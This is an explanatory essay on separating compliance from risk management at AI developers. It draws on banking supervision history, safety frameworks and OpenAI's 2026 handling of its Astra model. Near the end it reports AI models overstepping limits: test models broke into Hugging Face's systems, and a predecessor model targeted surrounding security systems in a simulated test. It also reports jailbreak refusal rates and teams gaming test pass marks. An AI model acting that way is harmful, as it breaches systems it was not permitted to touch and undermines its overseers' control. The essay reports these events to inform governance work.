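# Compliance Functions versus Risk Management Functions at AI Developers

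## What compliance does and what risk management does

A company's compliance function is the staff who identify the rules that bind the company, advise on them, test whether people follow them, and report breaches. Its risk management function is the staff who estimate how likely and how severe harms are, compare those estimates with the level of risk the company accepts, and challenge decisions that would exceed that level. Banks separated the two functions over several decades. Companies that build the most capable AI models now have to decide whether to do the same, as they appoint compliance officers, write their own safety policies, and become subject to new laws.

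Compliance staff check whether the company followed the rules, while risk managers judge whether a danger is acceptable. A company can follow the rules and still take an unacceptable risk, or break a rule when the risk is acceptable. The two functions are easy to confuse because both check the business without running it. Bank supervisors call any such unit a control function.

In an invented case, a developer's published policy requires it to test every new model for dangerous knowledge of biology before release. The team must finish the test at least 14 days before launch, and a model that scores 60 or more out of 100 can be released only with extra safeguards. The team tests the correct version of the model 20 days before launch, and it passes with a score of 41. Two of the testers are still uneasy. They used plain prompts, allowed one attempt per task and gave the model no search tools,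 and they suspect that someone who tried harder would get much more out of the model.

### Was the rule kept?

"Rule" here covers much more than law. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank regulation, and its papers contain the most careful definitions of both functions. Its *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005) counts statutes, supervisors' standards, market conventions, industry codes and a bank's internal code of conduct among the rules. By that definition, the developer's biology policy is a rule even if no statute requires it.

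In the same paper, compliance risk is the risk that a bank will suffer legal sanctions, financial loss or damaged reputation because it failed to comply. This definition covers losses to the company itself, so a developer that releases a dangerous model without breaking any rule may carry very little compliance risk.

Compliance staff work from the text of the rules and from records of dates, model versions, sign-offs and interviews. They provide advice, training and written guidance in advance, and report test results and breaches afterwards. The Basel Committee also expects them to look at new products early and to recommend corrections when they find a breach (*Compliance functions*, a chapter of its draft *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices*, 2026). Compliance units hire people who have a sound understanding of the rules and of what they mean for daily operations. A unit fails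 when its staff miss or hide a breach, or when nobody notices that a rule applied.

In the biology case, the compliance function would report no breach. The team used the right test on the right version, finished six days before the deadline, and filed a signed result below the threshold.

The Basel Committee wants compliance staff to assess whether a bank's compliance procedures are appropriate and to propose amendments, and it wants banks to observe the spirit of the law as well as the letter. A good compliance officer might therefore also point out that the policy sets no standard for how hard the testers must try, and suggest one. How much judgment the officer has to exercise depends partly on how the rule is worded. Had the policy required a test of the model's full ability, the plain prompts might have been a breach, and the officer would have needed a technical colleague to determine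 whether they were.

### Is the danger acceptable?

Risk managers start from the possible harm. According to the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), their tasks include identifying and measuring risks, setting limits and early warnings, challenging decisions that create serious risk, and reporting all of this to the board.

Risk management judges risks against the company's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk its board has said it will accept. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), guidance from an international body that coordinates financial regulation, describes how a firm turns that general statement into measurable limits for each business line. It also warns firms against simply copying their peers' limits or defaulting to the regulator's. The company therefore sets its own risk appetite, and a lawful product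 can fall outside it.

Risk managers work from less strictly defined inputs than compliance officers do, including test results, past incidents, hypothetical scenarios and expert opinion. The Basel Committee insists that quantitative models should supplement qualitative analysis, not replace it. Risk managers estimate the risk, compare it with the developer's risk appetite and make a recommendation. A risk unit needs people who know the product and the methods of risk analysis, and who are willing to tell business managers when they are wrong.

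For the biology case, a risk manager would treat the score of 41 as a minimum. If better prompts and tools added between 10 and 25 points on earlier models, the model's real ability lies somewhere from 51 to 66, and the top of that range is past the threshold of 60. Suppose the risk team estimates a 20 percent chance that the true score is 60 or more, and the board has said it will accept at most a 5 percent chance of releasing such a model without the extra safeguards. The estimate is four times the limit, so the risk team would recommend in its report either a retest with tools and repeated attempts or a release with the safeguards switched on, as though the model had failed. The Basel Committee similarly says that a bank should delay a new product until adequate risk management is in place. If management still wants to exceed a limit, it should tell the board.

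The 20 percent is a rough estimate. Another competent team might say 4 percent, which would put the release within the risk appetite. This uncertainty is a constant problem in judging risk, and it makes failure hard to recognise. A risk function has failed if a harm occurs that nobody had considered, or if nobody challenges a decision that exceeds the appetite. But an event with a 1 percent chance can happen even if nobody made a mistake, and a careless estimate can look fine for years. Banks check their estimates against what actually happened, which works tolerably for trading losses because results come in daily. Checking estimates about biological weapons this way would require a long run of results, which nobody wants.

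Banking's risk vocabulary also fits AI imperfectly because the losses fall on different people. A bank's risk appetite mainly concerns its own earnings and capital, and it can lose only so much before it breaches its obligations. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company, and no capital reserve would absorb it. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, observed that risk teams at large technology companies dealt mostly with business risks such as lawsuits and bad publicity. A company could therefore have an ordinary corporate risk management function in which nobody reads the results of biological risk tests on its models.

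### The three lines model

Most listed companies divide this work according to the three lines model. The first line is the people who run the business, who take and own the risks. The second line, which usually includes both compliance and risk management, oversees and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit.

Schuett maps the model onto an AI company. Research leads, product managers and the executives above them form the first line. A risk management team and a legal and compliance team form the second. However, Schuett counts the compliance team as first line if it is responsible for keeping the rules and does more than advise. The two uneasy testers are also hard to place. They are first line if they belong to the development team. Schuett notes that technical safety teams could do second-line work but rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management.

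The standard texts differ in emphasis on how independent the second line should be. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body that publishes the best-known version of the model, treats the lines as roles that a company may blend or separate. In its view, second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. The Basel Committee asks for more independence, with risk managers taking no part in earning revenue and the chief risk officer reporting directly to the board or its risk committee.

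The model is popular, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. One criticism Schuett collects, that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, applies directly to the biology case. If the testers mention their doubts only to each other, the compliance officer and the risk manager both receive a file containing the number 41, and the risk manager has no particular reason to treat it as a lower bound.

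"Internal audit" can loosely mean any audit that a company's own staff carry out. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses the narrower sense from corporate governance, in which internal audit is a specific team, independent of senior management, that reports to the board on whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work. Compliance staff write guidance and risk managers help to set limits, so neither can assess the result impartially. Auditors should not help design or operate the controls they review, according to the Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026).

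At the developer, an auditor could check whether the compliance officer looked at the right records and whether the risk team's 20 percent estimate has any basis. The auditor could also examine the test itself. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) include in the possible scope of such audits whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect a model's real behaviour, though they expect this kind of audit to be the most costly and to go out of date fastest. If management and the risk function disagree significantly about the level of risk and the risk function has not told the board, the Basel Committee expects the head of internal audit to do so. An example would be a research lead who puts the risk at 2 percent and a risk manager who still believes it is 20 percent but lets the matter drop.

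### Adherence and adequacy

The developer's biology policy belongs to a larger type of document called a safety framework. A safety framework is a frontier AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each capability requires. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

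A company's conduct under such a framework can fail on adherence, which is whether the company did what the framework requires, or on adequacy, which is whether doing so keeps risk acceptably low. Homewood and colleagues similarly distinguish between a compliance review, in which outsiders test adherence, and an adequacy review, in which they examine whether the framework and how the company carries it out are good enough for the danger.

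Either can hold without the other. The table varies the biology case to give all four combinations.

| Combination | What happened | Compliance function reports | Risk management function reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherent, adequate | The framework requires tools and repeated attempts. The team used both, and the score was 38. | No breach | Risk within appetite |
| Adherent, inadequate | The framework sets only a deadline and a threshold. The team met both with plain prompts, and the score was 41. | No breach, perhaps with a suggested amendment | Risk probably above appetite; retest or add safeguards |
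| Not adherent, adequate | The framework requires tools and repeated attempts. The team skipped them to make the launch date. | Breach | Risk unknown; run the full test before release |
| Not adherent, inadequate | The framework sets only a deadline and a threshold. The team tested an older version of the model. | Breach | Risk unknown, and curing the breach would not settle it |

The second row is the original case, and it is the misleading one because the compliance report looks like good news. Starling Insights, which covers bank supervision, quotes the Basel Committee's 2026 draft as saying that regulatory compliance alone "does not necessarily guarantee that risks are contained". Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate compliance review could create a false sense of security. An accurate review could do the same if a board member takes "no breach" to mean "safe".

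In a variant of the last row, the team thinks the prescribed test is too weak and instead runs a much harder one, on which the model does badly. The team has broken the rule but probably left the company better informed. The compliance officer should still record a breach, because otherwise the next team to depart from the framework will offer the same justification, perhaps with less reason.

### Four views on dividing the work

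People who put rules first would fix the biology case by rewriting the framework to specify the tools and the number of attempts, and to let an officer block the release until the officer can confirm from the logs that the team complied. They object to the 20 percent because a manager close to a launch date can talk it down to 4.

Those who put judgment first answer that the next model may need a test nobody has written yet, and that staff with a checklist tend to stop looking once they finish it. They would rather give the risk manager the authority to act on the testers' suspicion, whether or not a rule covers it.

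People also disagree about where compliance and risk staff should sit, and either answer is compatible with either of the views above. Some want these staff in separate offices with their own route to the board, because a research lead has a strong incentive to discount bad news about a launch. Others want the control work built into the development teams, because it was the testers who noticed that something was wrong.

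## How banks came to separate the two functions

Compliance and risk management started in different parts of the bank and for years had little to do with each other. Lawyers built compliance in response to statutes and prosecutors, while traders and lenders developed risk management to work out how much they could lose. Supervisors later decided how the two should fit together, but they left banks more freedom than the phrase "separate functions" suggests.

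### Two origins

Brokers had compliance staff before most banks did. Since 1964 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has had the power to punish a brokerage firm for failing to supervise an employee who breaks securities law, so firms hired people to review trades and record their reviews. Money-laundering law gave banks a similar reason to hire compliance staff. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required them to keep records and report large cash transactions, and since 1987 US regulators have made every bank name someone responsible for meeting those requirements.

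Melwani (2015), in *Refining Compliance Within Large Banking Organizations in a Post SR 08-8 World*, finds no single moment when compliance departments began, but considers the 1991 US sentencing guidelines for organisations the most important step in their development. Under those guidelines, a convicted company receives a lighter sentence if it can show that it had an effective compliance programme, with written standards, senior oversight, monitoring and consistent discipline. In 1996, a Delaware court warned in the Caremark case that directors could be liable if their company had no such programme.

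Companies built compliance departments to qualify for the lighter sentence. A programme that left no records was of little use in court, so the departments kept extensive records, and many reported to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. Melwani also notes that a programme that finds misconduct creates evidence that prosecutors and plaintiffs can use, so a good programme might hurt the company more than a weak one.

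Risk management at banks began with calculating possible losses. Lenders had long used credit committees to judge borrowers, but by the late 1980s large banks also held trading positions whose value changed by the minute, and their executives wanted one figure for how much the bank could lose. That figure was value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 99 percent level, the bank should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. J.P. Morgan published its method for calculating value at risk in 1994.

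The person who estimates a bank's possible trading losses should not gain from a low estimate. In 1995 Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed after Nick Leeson, who ran both the trading and the settlement of trades in its Singapore office, hid losses of more than £800 million. The following year the Basel Committee let banks use their own value-at-risk models to set capital against trading losses, provided that a unit independent of the traders was in charge of the models and compared the estimates with results. With a correct model at the 99 percent level, losses exceed the estimate on an average of 2.5 days in 250 trading days. Supervisors tolerated up to four such days. If there were five to nine, they could raise the bank's capital requirement. If there were ten or more, they presumed that the model was wrong, because a correct model would produce that many in fewer than one 250-day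 period in a thousand.

The title of chief risk officer dates from the same years. Most accounts say James Lam was the first to hold it, in 1993 at GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm. The job was to add up credit, market and operational risks, which separate departments had measured until then. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems.

### What the Basel Committee asked for

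In September 1998 the Basel Committee published a framework for internal control in banks. Its three aims were efficient operations, reliable information and compliance with the law. The Committee wanted banks to assign conflicting duties, such as Leeson's, to different people, but none of the framework's 13 principles called for a compliance department. The Committee addressed that subject in a draft in October 2003 and in a final paper, *Compliance and the compliance function in banks*, in April 2005.

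The final paper has ten principles. The board oversees compliance risk, approves the compliance policy and assesses at least once a year how well the bank is managing the risk. Senior managers manage that risk day to day, issue the policy and set up a permanent compliance function. The function has to be independent and properly resourced. It advises, tests and reports, and internal audit periodically reviews its work. The last two principles concern foreign law and outsourcing.

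By independence the Basel Committee means four things:

- The function has a formal status, in a document that goes to all staff.
- One senior person, with no business line to run, heads it.
- Compliance staff have no other duties that conflict with compliance, and their pay does not depend on the results of the business line they check.
- They can open any file they need and question any employee, and they can investigate on their own initiative. If the normal route upward fails them, they can go straight to the board.

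None of this forbids compliance officers to work closely with the business. The Committee expects them to, because they will hear of problems sooner.

Some of the wording changed a good deal between the draft, the Basel Committee's *The compliance function in banks* (2003), and the final text.

| Point | Draft, October 2003 | Final text, April 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| What the function is | An independent function that identifies, assesses, advises on, monitors and reports on compliance risk | The staff who carry out compliance duties, whatever the structure |
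| Reporting lines | All compliance staff report to the head of compliance | Staff in a business unit may report to its managers if they also report to the head of compliance |
| Duties that compliance staff do not carry out | Another independent function takes them on | The bank allocates them clearly and makes the departments cooperate |
| Departure of the head of compliance | The supervisor hears of it | The supervisor and the board hear of it, with the reasons |
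| Outsourcing | The head of compliance must remain an employee | The head of compliance oversees the work; the condition about employment is gone |

Most of these changes loosened the structure. Singh (2005), in the editorial *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, explains that they did so because the draft definition seemed to give one department sole responsibility for compliance risk, when in practice banks' legal departments and risk committees shared the job. The final text therefore starts from the risk and makes it everyone's concern. This was realistic, but the Committee had warned in the draft that compliance officers who report to managers in their own business unit may lose their independence, and under the final text only the second reporting line protects them.

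The Committee clearly separated compliance from internal audit, but not from risk management. A bank may put compliance inside its operational risk group, or keep the two apart and require them to cooperate. In either case, the Committee regards compliance as "a core risk management activity". The 2005 paper requires compliance to have its own duties, head and access to the board, but not a separate office.

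In February 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published a consolidated draft of all its guidelines, with comments open until 26 June. The draft is about 75 percent shorter than the originals, and the Committee does not intend it to add new expectations. The compliance chapter has eight principles because the Committee merged the three on senior management into one. The Committee now describes an independent compliance function as a key part of the second line, and it still allows parts of that function to sit within a risk management group. Its decisions have no legal force, so what a bank has to do depends on its national supervisor.

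### What changed after the 2008 crisis

In October 2008, the US Federal Reserve sent large banks a supervisory letter on compliance, known as SR 08-8. The letter came a month after Lehman Brothers failed, but it was not about mortgage losses. According to Melwani, the Federal Reserve used it to endorse the 2005 Basel principles and explain what they meant for large US banks: a firm-wide compliance programme, independent compliance staff, and clear duties for the board and senior managers.

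The letter also told banks not to tie compliance staff's pay to the performance of the business line. Melwani doubts that a bank can fully manage this, because bonuses come out of revenue the business lines earn. In a 2011 industry survey, 60 percent of respondents took part in an incentive plan. The Basel Committee generally accepts pay tied to the profit of the whole bank, but a compliance officer on such a plan can still gain by approving a large and doubtful deal. The gap in pay may matter as much, because it is hard to overrule someone whom the bank plainly values more. Melwani puts average total pay at $125,000 for compliance staff and roughly $300,000 for a mid-level employee who brings in revenue.

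Compliance departments grew quickly all the same. HSBC hired 3,000 compliance staff in 2013, which took its total past 5,000.

The crisis had a more direct effect on risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, started a programme of "heightened expectations" for large banks in 2010 and turned it into formal guidelines in 2014. As the OCC (2025) describes them, the guidelines set minimum standards for a bank's risk governance framework and for the board's oversight of it, and applied to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The framework had to cover eight kinds of risk, including credit, liquidity and compliance risk, so risk managers became involved in compliance, which had once been left to lawyers.

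The Basel Committee's 2015 governance principles kept the two functions distinct. One principle called for an independent risk management function under a chief risk officer, and another called for a compliance function. The Committee wanted both functions to have authority and access to the board. It also objected to "dual hatting", in which a chief operating officer or chief financial officer also serves as chief risk officer. The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Supervisory Guidance* (2018) put forward core principles for independent risk management at large US firms.

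### Where to put compliance

Since the standards left the reporting line open, banks tried three arrangements, and Melwani collects the arguments for each.

Placing compliance under a bank's general counsel keeps it close to the lawyers who interpret the law, and who need the same statutes and often the same facts as compliance officers. But the general counsel has to defend the bank, and may have to argue in court for a transaction that the compliance officer thought was wrong. Some lawyers reply that a modern general counsel asks what is right as well as what is legal. Compliance professionals, who have a stake in the question, have largely rejected this arrangement.

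If compliance reports to the chief risk officer, the board can compare legal risks with all the others. The Federal Reserve counted this wider view as a benefit in SR 08-8. The weakness is that legal duties become one more category to score. A bank can satisfy the letter of a rule and rate the risk as low, when a more independent compliance officer would have objected that the transaction violated the rule's spirit. Compliance's standing also depends on that of the risk department. If business heads do not treat the chief risk officer as an equal, they will hardly listen to someone who works for that officer.

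A stand-alone compliance department that reports directly to the board avoids both problems. Regulators tend to like this arrangement because no intermediary can soften the department's reports before they reach the board. But a separate department costs more and can become isolated. A bank that operates in many countries may also find it impractical for one department to handle conflicting national laws.

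These are mostly the opinions of consultants, lawyers and compliance officers. Melwani cites no comparison of how often banks with each layout broke the law or suffered large losses, so the evidence doesn't show which layout is better. The choice probably depends on which failure a company has most reason to fear. A developer whose lawyers expect lawsuits over its models would have particular reason to keep compliance out of the legal department, because the lawyers will want as little as possible in writing about a weak safety test.

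### US supervisors turn against process findings

Since 2025, US bank supervisors have moved away from the oversight they built after the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that examiners spend too much time on paperwork and too little on risks that could cause a bank to fail. The dispute centres on the "matter requiring attention", a formal finding by examiners of a problem that the bank must correct.

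In October 2025, Aiken and Williams told the Federal Reserve's examiners not to let processes, procedures and documentation distract them from material financial risks (*Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, 2025). Guynn and Williams turned this into a test in April 2026 (*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, 2026). Examiners may now issue a finding on safety and soundness only if the deficiency would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, or has already done significant harm. For an enforcement action, both the probability and the harm must be "abnormal", which means substantially higher than significant. Examiners need enough evidence to make their estimate plausible.

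This applies the risk manager's method to the supervisors, and it handles rare disasters badly. Suppose one flaw has a 50 percent chance of costing a bank $100 million and another has a 1 percent chance of costing it $10 billion. The expected loss is $50 million from the first and $100 million from the second, yet an examiner would find it easier to call the first probability significant. Guynn and Williams give two examples of harm that is clearly large enough, including a loss that leaves the bank less than well capitalised, but they give no figure for the probability.

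The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) wrote a similar standard into a joint regulation that took effect on 2 November 2026. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an imprudent practice justifies a finding only if it has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or if examiners could reasonably expect it to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners can still raise smaller weaknesses as "observations", which a bank can ignore.

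The one large exception is an actual violation of banking law, which supports a finding without proof of harm. An examiner who discovers a breach therefore has grounds to act, while one who discovers that a bank ignores its risk department must first connect this to a material financial risk. The rule leaves the legal check in place and makes it harder to criticise weak risk management, although the agencies present it as a turn from paperwork to risk. The Federal Reserve used to take a very different view. Its *Supervisory Guidance for Assessing Risk Management at Supervised Institutions* treats a bank's failure to set up an adequate structure for managing risk as unsafe and unsound conduct in itself.

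Barr (2025), a governor of the Federal Reserve, made the main argument against the change in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*. Barr argued that weak management usually shows up in inconsistent processes and unclear lines of responsibility before it causes a shortage of capital, and that by the time examiners can demonstrate financial harm, they may be too late to prevent it. Under the agencies' proposed rule, a bank with very poor controls on money laundering might not receive a finding unless it had broken the law or examiners could show financial harm.

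Some of the 36 people and groups who commented on the agencies' proposal made much the same argument. The OCC (2026) replied that these critics had not demonstrated a link between weak procedures and later losses, and that the claim did not fit the agencies' experience. It cited the bank failures of March 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank's, as a reason to concentrate on financial weaknesses. But an OCC working paper by Gaul and Jones (2021) gives Barr some support. It found that examiners' ratings of a bank's management helped to predict the bank's later performance and risk. That weakens the agencies' reply, but these ratings cover management as a whole, and the agencies could still be right about many individual findings, such as a missing document.

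Another dispute is about who confirms that a bank has fixed a problem. Federal Reserve examiners used to check this themselves, but now they rely on the bank's internal auditors unless the bank has no effective audit function or its auditors have not checked the fix. Barr objected that the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had tried something similar, and that the regulator's inspector general criticised the practice in 2018. The April version partly addresses this by requiring examiners to assess the auditors' work before relying on it. But examiners can no longer wait to see whether a fix lasts. If it fails, they issue a new finding.

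Outside scrutiny is shrinking in other ways too. The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, is limiting the number of days examiners may spend at a bank, Sanneh reported in September in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve planned to cut its Washington supervision division's staff by 30 percent by the end of 2026. The OCC has also proposed to apply its 2014 guidelines only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, by KPMG's count in *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). In June 2026 Barr predicted that problems from the looser rules would build up over several years, according to Bloomberg's *Fed’s Barr Warns of Risks Tied to Looser Wall Street Bank Rules* (2026).

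A bank's duties have changed less than its examiners' powers. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *OCC and FDIC Redefine Unsafe or Unsound Practices* that the standards of prudent risk management remain the same and that examiners keep their discretion over ratings. The bank's own risk managers are now responsible for more of the work of finding problems early. Some commenters feared that banks would respond to the regulation by improving their financial results at the expense of controls. It has been in force for about a month, so it is too early to tell whether this will happen.

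### What banks had that AI developers lack

Three features of banking helped the division of labour to work, and none of them is a matter of organisation charts.

The Federal Reserve's *SR 96-14* (1996) includes a bank's condition, its management processes and its compliance with the law among the things an examination evaluates, so the same outside examiners look at the work of both functions. On-site examinations normally take place every 12 months, or every 18 for banks that qualify. Nearly 200 more banks may qualify for the longer cycle, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. A risk manager whom the business overrules can warn that the examiners will ask about the decision. The same warning carries less weight at an AI developer, because no public authority inspects the company on a fixed cycle and rates its management.

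Banks also have loss data from daily trading and large numbers of loans. Risk managers can use this data to challenge a business head's confidence, and the board can use it to judge the risk department. If an AI developer estimates that a model has a 1 percent chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, it gets only one result a year to check the estimate against, so it would need 250 years to collect as many results as a trading desk produces in one. Developers can collect data on smaller incidents and near misses, but they would have to assume that these are informative about the risk of a catastrophe.

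The third feature is licensing. A bank needs a charter to operate and deposit insurance to attract ordinary customers, and the FDIC can end that insurance over unsafe practices. Regulators can also fine a bank or order it to stop a practice. A compliance officer's warning about such penalties therefore concerns the survival of the business. An AI developer can face fines and lawsuits, but it has no charter for a regulator to revoke.

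The new US standard for bank examiners would transfer poorly to AI developers, because an overseer who looked only for financial harm to the developer would have no reason to raise the weak test in the biology case. A developer that borrows from banking would do better with the Basel Committee's four elements of independence, which it can adopt without waiting for a regulator. It would still need a substitute for the bank supervisor, who is told when the head of compliance leaves and why.

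## The case for fixed rules and officers who enforce them

No outside examiner visits an AI developer every year, so it depends heavily on its own staff to restrain it. Advocates of fixed rules doubt that staff can do this case by case. They want the company to decide in advance what would make it stop, write that down, and give an officer the power to enforce it.

By the time a model is ready for release, the company has spent a great deal on it, competitors may be about to launch theirs, and the people who estimate the risk work alongside people whose results for the year depend on the launch. In the biology case, a manager who settles each doubtful assumption slightly in favour of release can lower the estimate from 20 percent to 4 percent without lying or making any indefensible choice. The people who set the 5 percent limit did so a year earlier, without knowing which model it would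 delay.

Outsiders can also check whether a developer has followed a written rule. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it launched a new coding model, Fortune (2026) reported. The group could make that charge only because OpenAI had published the commitments. OpenAI could have dismissed an accusation of poor judgment much more easily. Third-party compliance reviews also need written rules to check against.

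Rules also help junior staff, because a tester who thinks a model is dangerous only has to show that the team skipped a step, rather than persuade a research lead who outranks the tester and may know more. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tells evaluators to use a model's most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the best supporting software available. It also lets any employee report a suspected violation. If these rules had applied in the biology case, the two uneasy testers could have reported a specific violation rather than a general concern.

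### Rules and standards

Most legal scholars who debate this choice start from the economic analysis in Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers set a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before anyone drives, while a court decides what a standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, requires afterwards. Both take judgment, but with a rule most of it happens earlier.

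Rules cost more to write than standards because someone has to investigate in advance, but they cost less to use because people don't have to guess what a court will think and courts don't have to decide each case afresh. Rules therefore save money when the same situation keeps coming up. If a testing rule costs $3 million to research and saves $200,000 per release in arguments over what testing is required, it recoups its cost after 15 releases.

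Kaplow's argument supports rules for the routine tests that every new model needs before release. It gives less support to rules for the first model that reaches a company's highest danger level, because that happens once and without precedent. People who put rules first care most about the decision on that model. They can reply that Kaplow mainly compares the costs of writing, learning and applying the law, whereas they worry that the person who decides has a reason to get it wrong.

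In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues applied the distinction to what regulators should demand of AI developers. They grant that specific rules give more certainty and are easier to enforce, but warn that such rules can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and probably moving towards rules over time. They favour this approach because the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices. A company writing rules for itself has more expertise than a regulator, but it faces the same uncertainty about the risks.

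### When a fixed rule beats a biased expert

A simple mathematical example makes the trade-off between fixed rules and case-by-case judgment exact. Suppose each new AI model needs x weeks of safety testing, where x varies across models with mean m and variance s². A decision-maker can see x but, under commercial pressure, always allows b weeks too few. A fixed rule sets testing at m weeks for every model. The loss from a mistake is the square of the number of weeks by which testing is too short or too long.

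Under discretion, the company tests for x − b weeks, so the error is always b and the loss is always b². Under the rule, the error is m − x, and its average square is the variance, s². The rule is therefore better only when b² exceeds s², that is, when the bias is larger than the typical spread in the testing time models need.

In the two cases below, the average need is 10 weeks and the decision-maker always stops 4 weeks early.

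| Case | Weeks of testing that models need | Cost of discretion | Cost of a 10-week rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | 7 or 13, equally often | 4² = 16 | 3² = 9 |
| Varied models | 4 or 16, equally often | 4² = 16 | 6² = 36 |

The rule wins when models are similar and loses badly when they vary. Two changes help it.

The first is to drop the assumption that too much testing is as bad as too little. Suppose that testing too little is four times as bad as testing too much by the same amount, and that the decision-maker's bias stays at 4 weeks. Discretion then produces a loss of 64, because all its errors are on the short side. A sensible rule-writer would set the rule above the average. For varied models the best figure is 13.6 weeks, which produces a loss of 57.6, so the rule now does slightly better than discretion in the case where it had done worse.

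The other change is to make the rule more detailed. Kaplow stressed that rules need not be crude. Suppose that costs are equal again, and that a preliminary test sorts the varied models into those that need 4 weeks and those that need 16, with nine in ten sorted correctly. The best rule is then 5.2 weeks for the low group and 14.8 for the high group. Its cost is about 13, down from 36 and below the 16 for discretion. Safety frameworks are designed roughly this way, using capability thresholds to determine which safeguards a model needs.

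The model omits the random mistakes that decision-makers would make because they don't see x perfectly, and these would make discretion work less well. But it also omits that people can game a rule. A team that knows the pass mark can pick prompts that keep the score under it, which makes the sorting test less accurate than it looks.

Companies can also rewrite their rules. OpenAI at first promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but it dropped that limit in April 2025, sixteen months after the first version of its framework, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment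 to pause unilaterally. If the people who feel the pressure to launch can change the rule while a model is awaiting release, the revision reintroduces the bias b.

### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

The best recent evidence for fixed rules is OpenAI's treatment of Astra, which it released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

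On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue.

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described larger stoppages. A second cause of these was an earlier incident in which OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not one of these models. Several of the stoppages involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

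| What OpenAI stopped | Why | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or reach the internet through tools | The Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI cleared the workloads one at a time, some with further changes |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, including some Astra training | The break-in; OpenAI wanted to secure its training systems and extend monitoring | Work resumed after two weeks, at first on a smaller scale |
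| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment and safer training systems | It restarted the run on 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability | Work resumed as it met the controls; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the host computer. In the same statement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also never targeted the surrounding security systems in a simulated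 test where Sol did so 56 percent of the time.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A limited set of organisations got access first, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

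### Whether the rule did the work

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. That is partly right, but the framework's strictest clause never visibly took effect.

The halt applies to a model at the Critical level. From 7 August until the end of the month, OpenAI's position was only that it could not rule that level out, and by the time it found that the model was at that level, it had already decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI could also argue that the halt ends once it has specified Critical-level controls, and that it did so on 7 August. Outsiders cannot check this, because the framework lists the required security controls only for the lower, High level. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the responses to Critical thresholds were still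 unspecified. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A compliance officer who wanted to enforce the halt would therefore have had to decide whether "cannot rule out" counts as Critical and whether a list of new controls counts as a standard, even though the rule was meant to make such judgments unnecessary.

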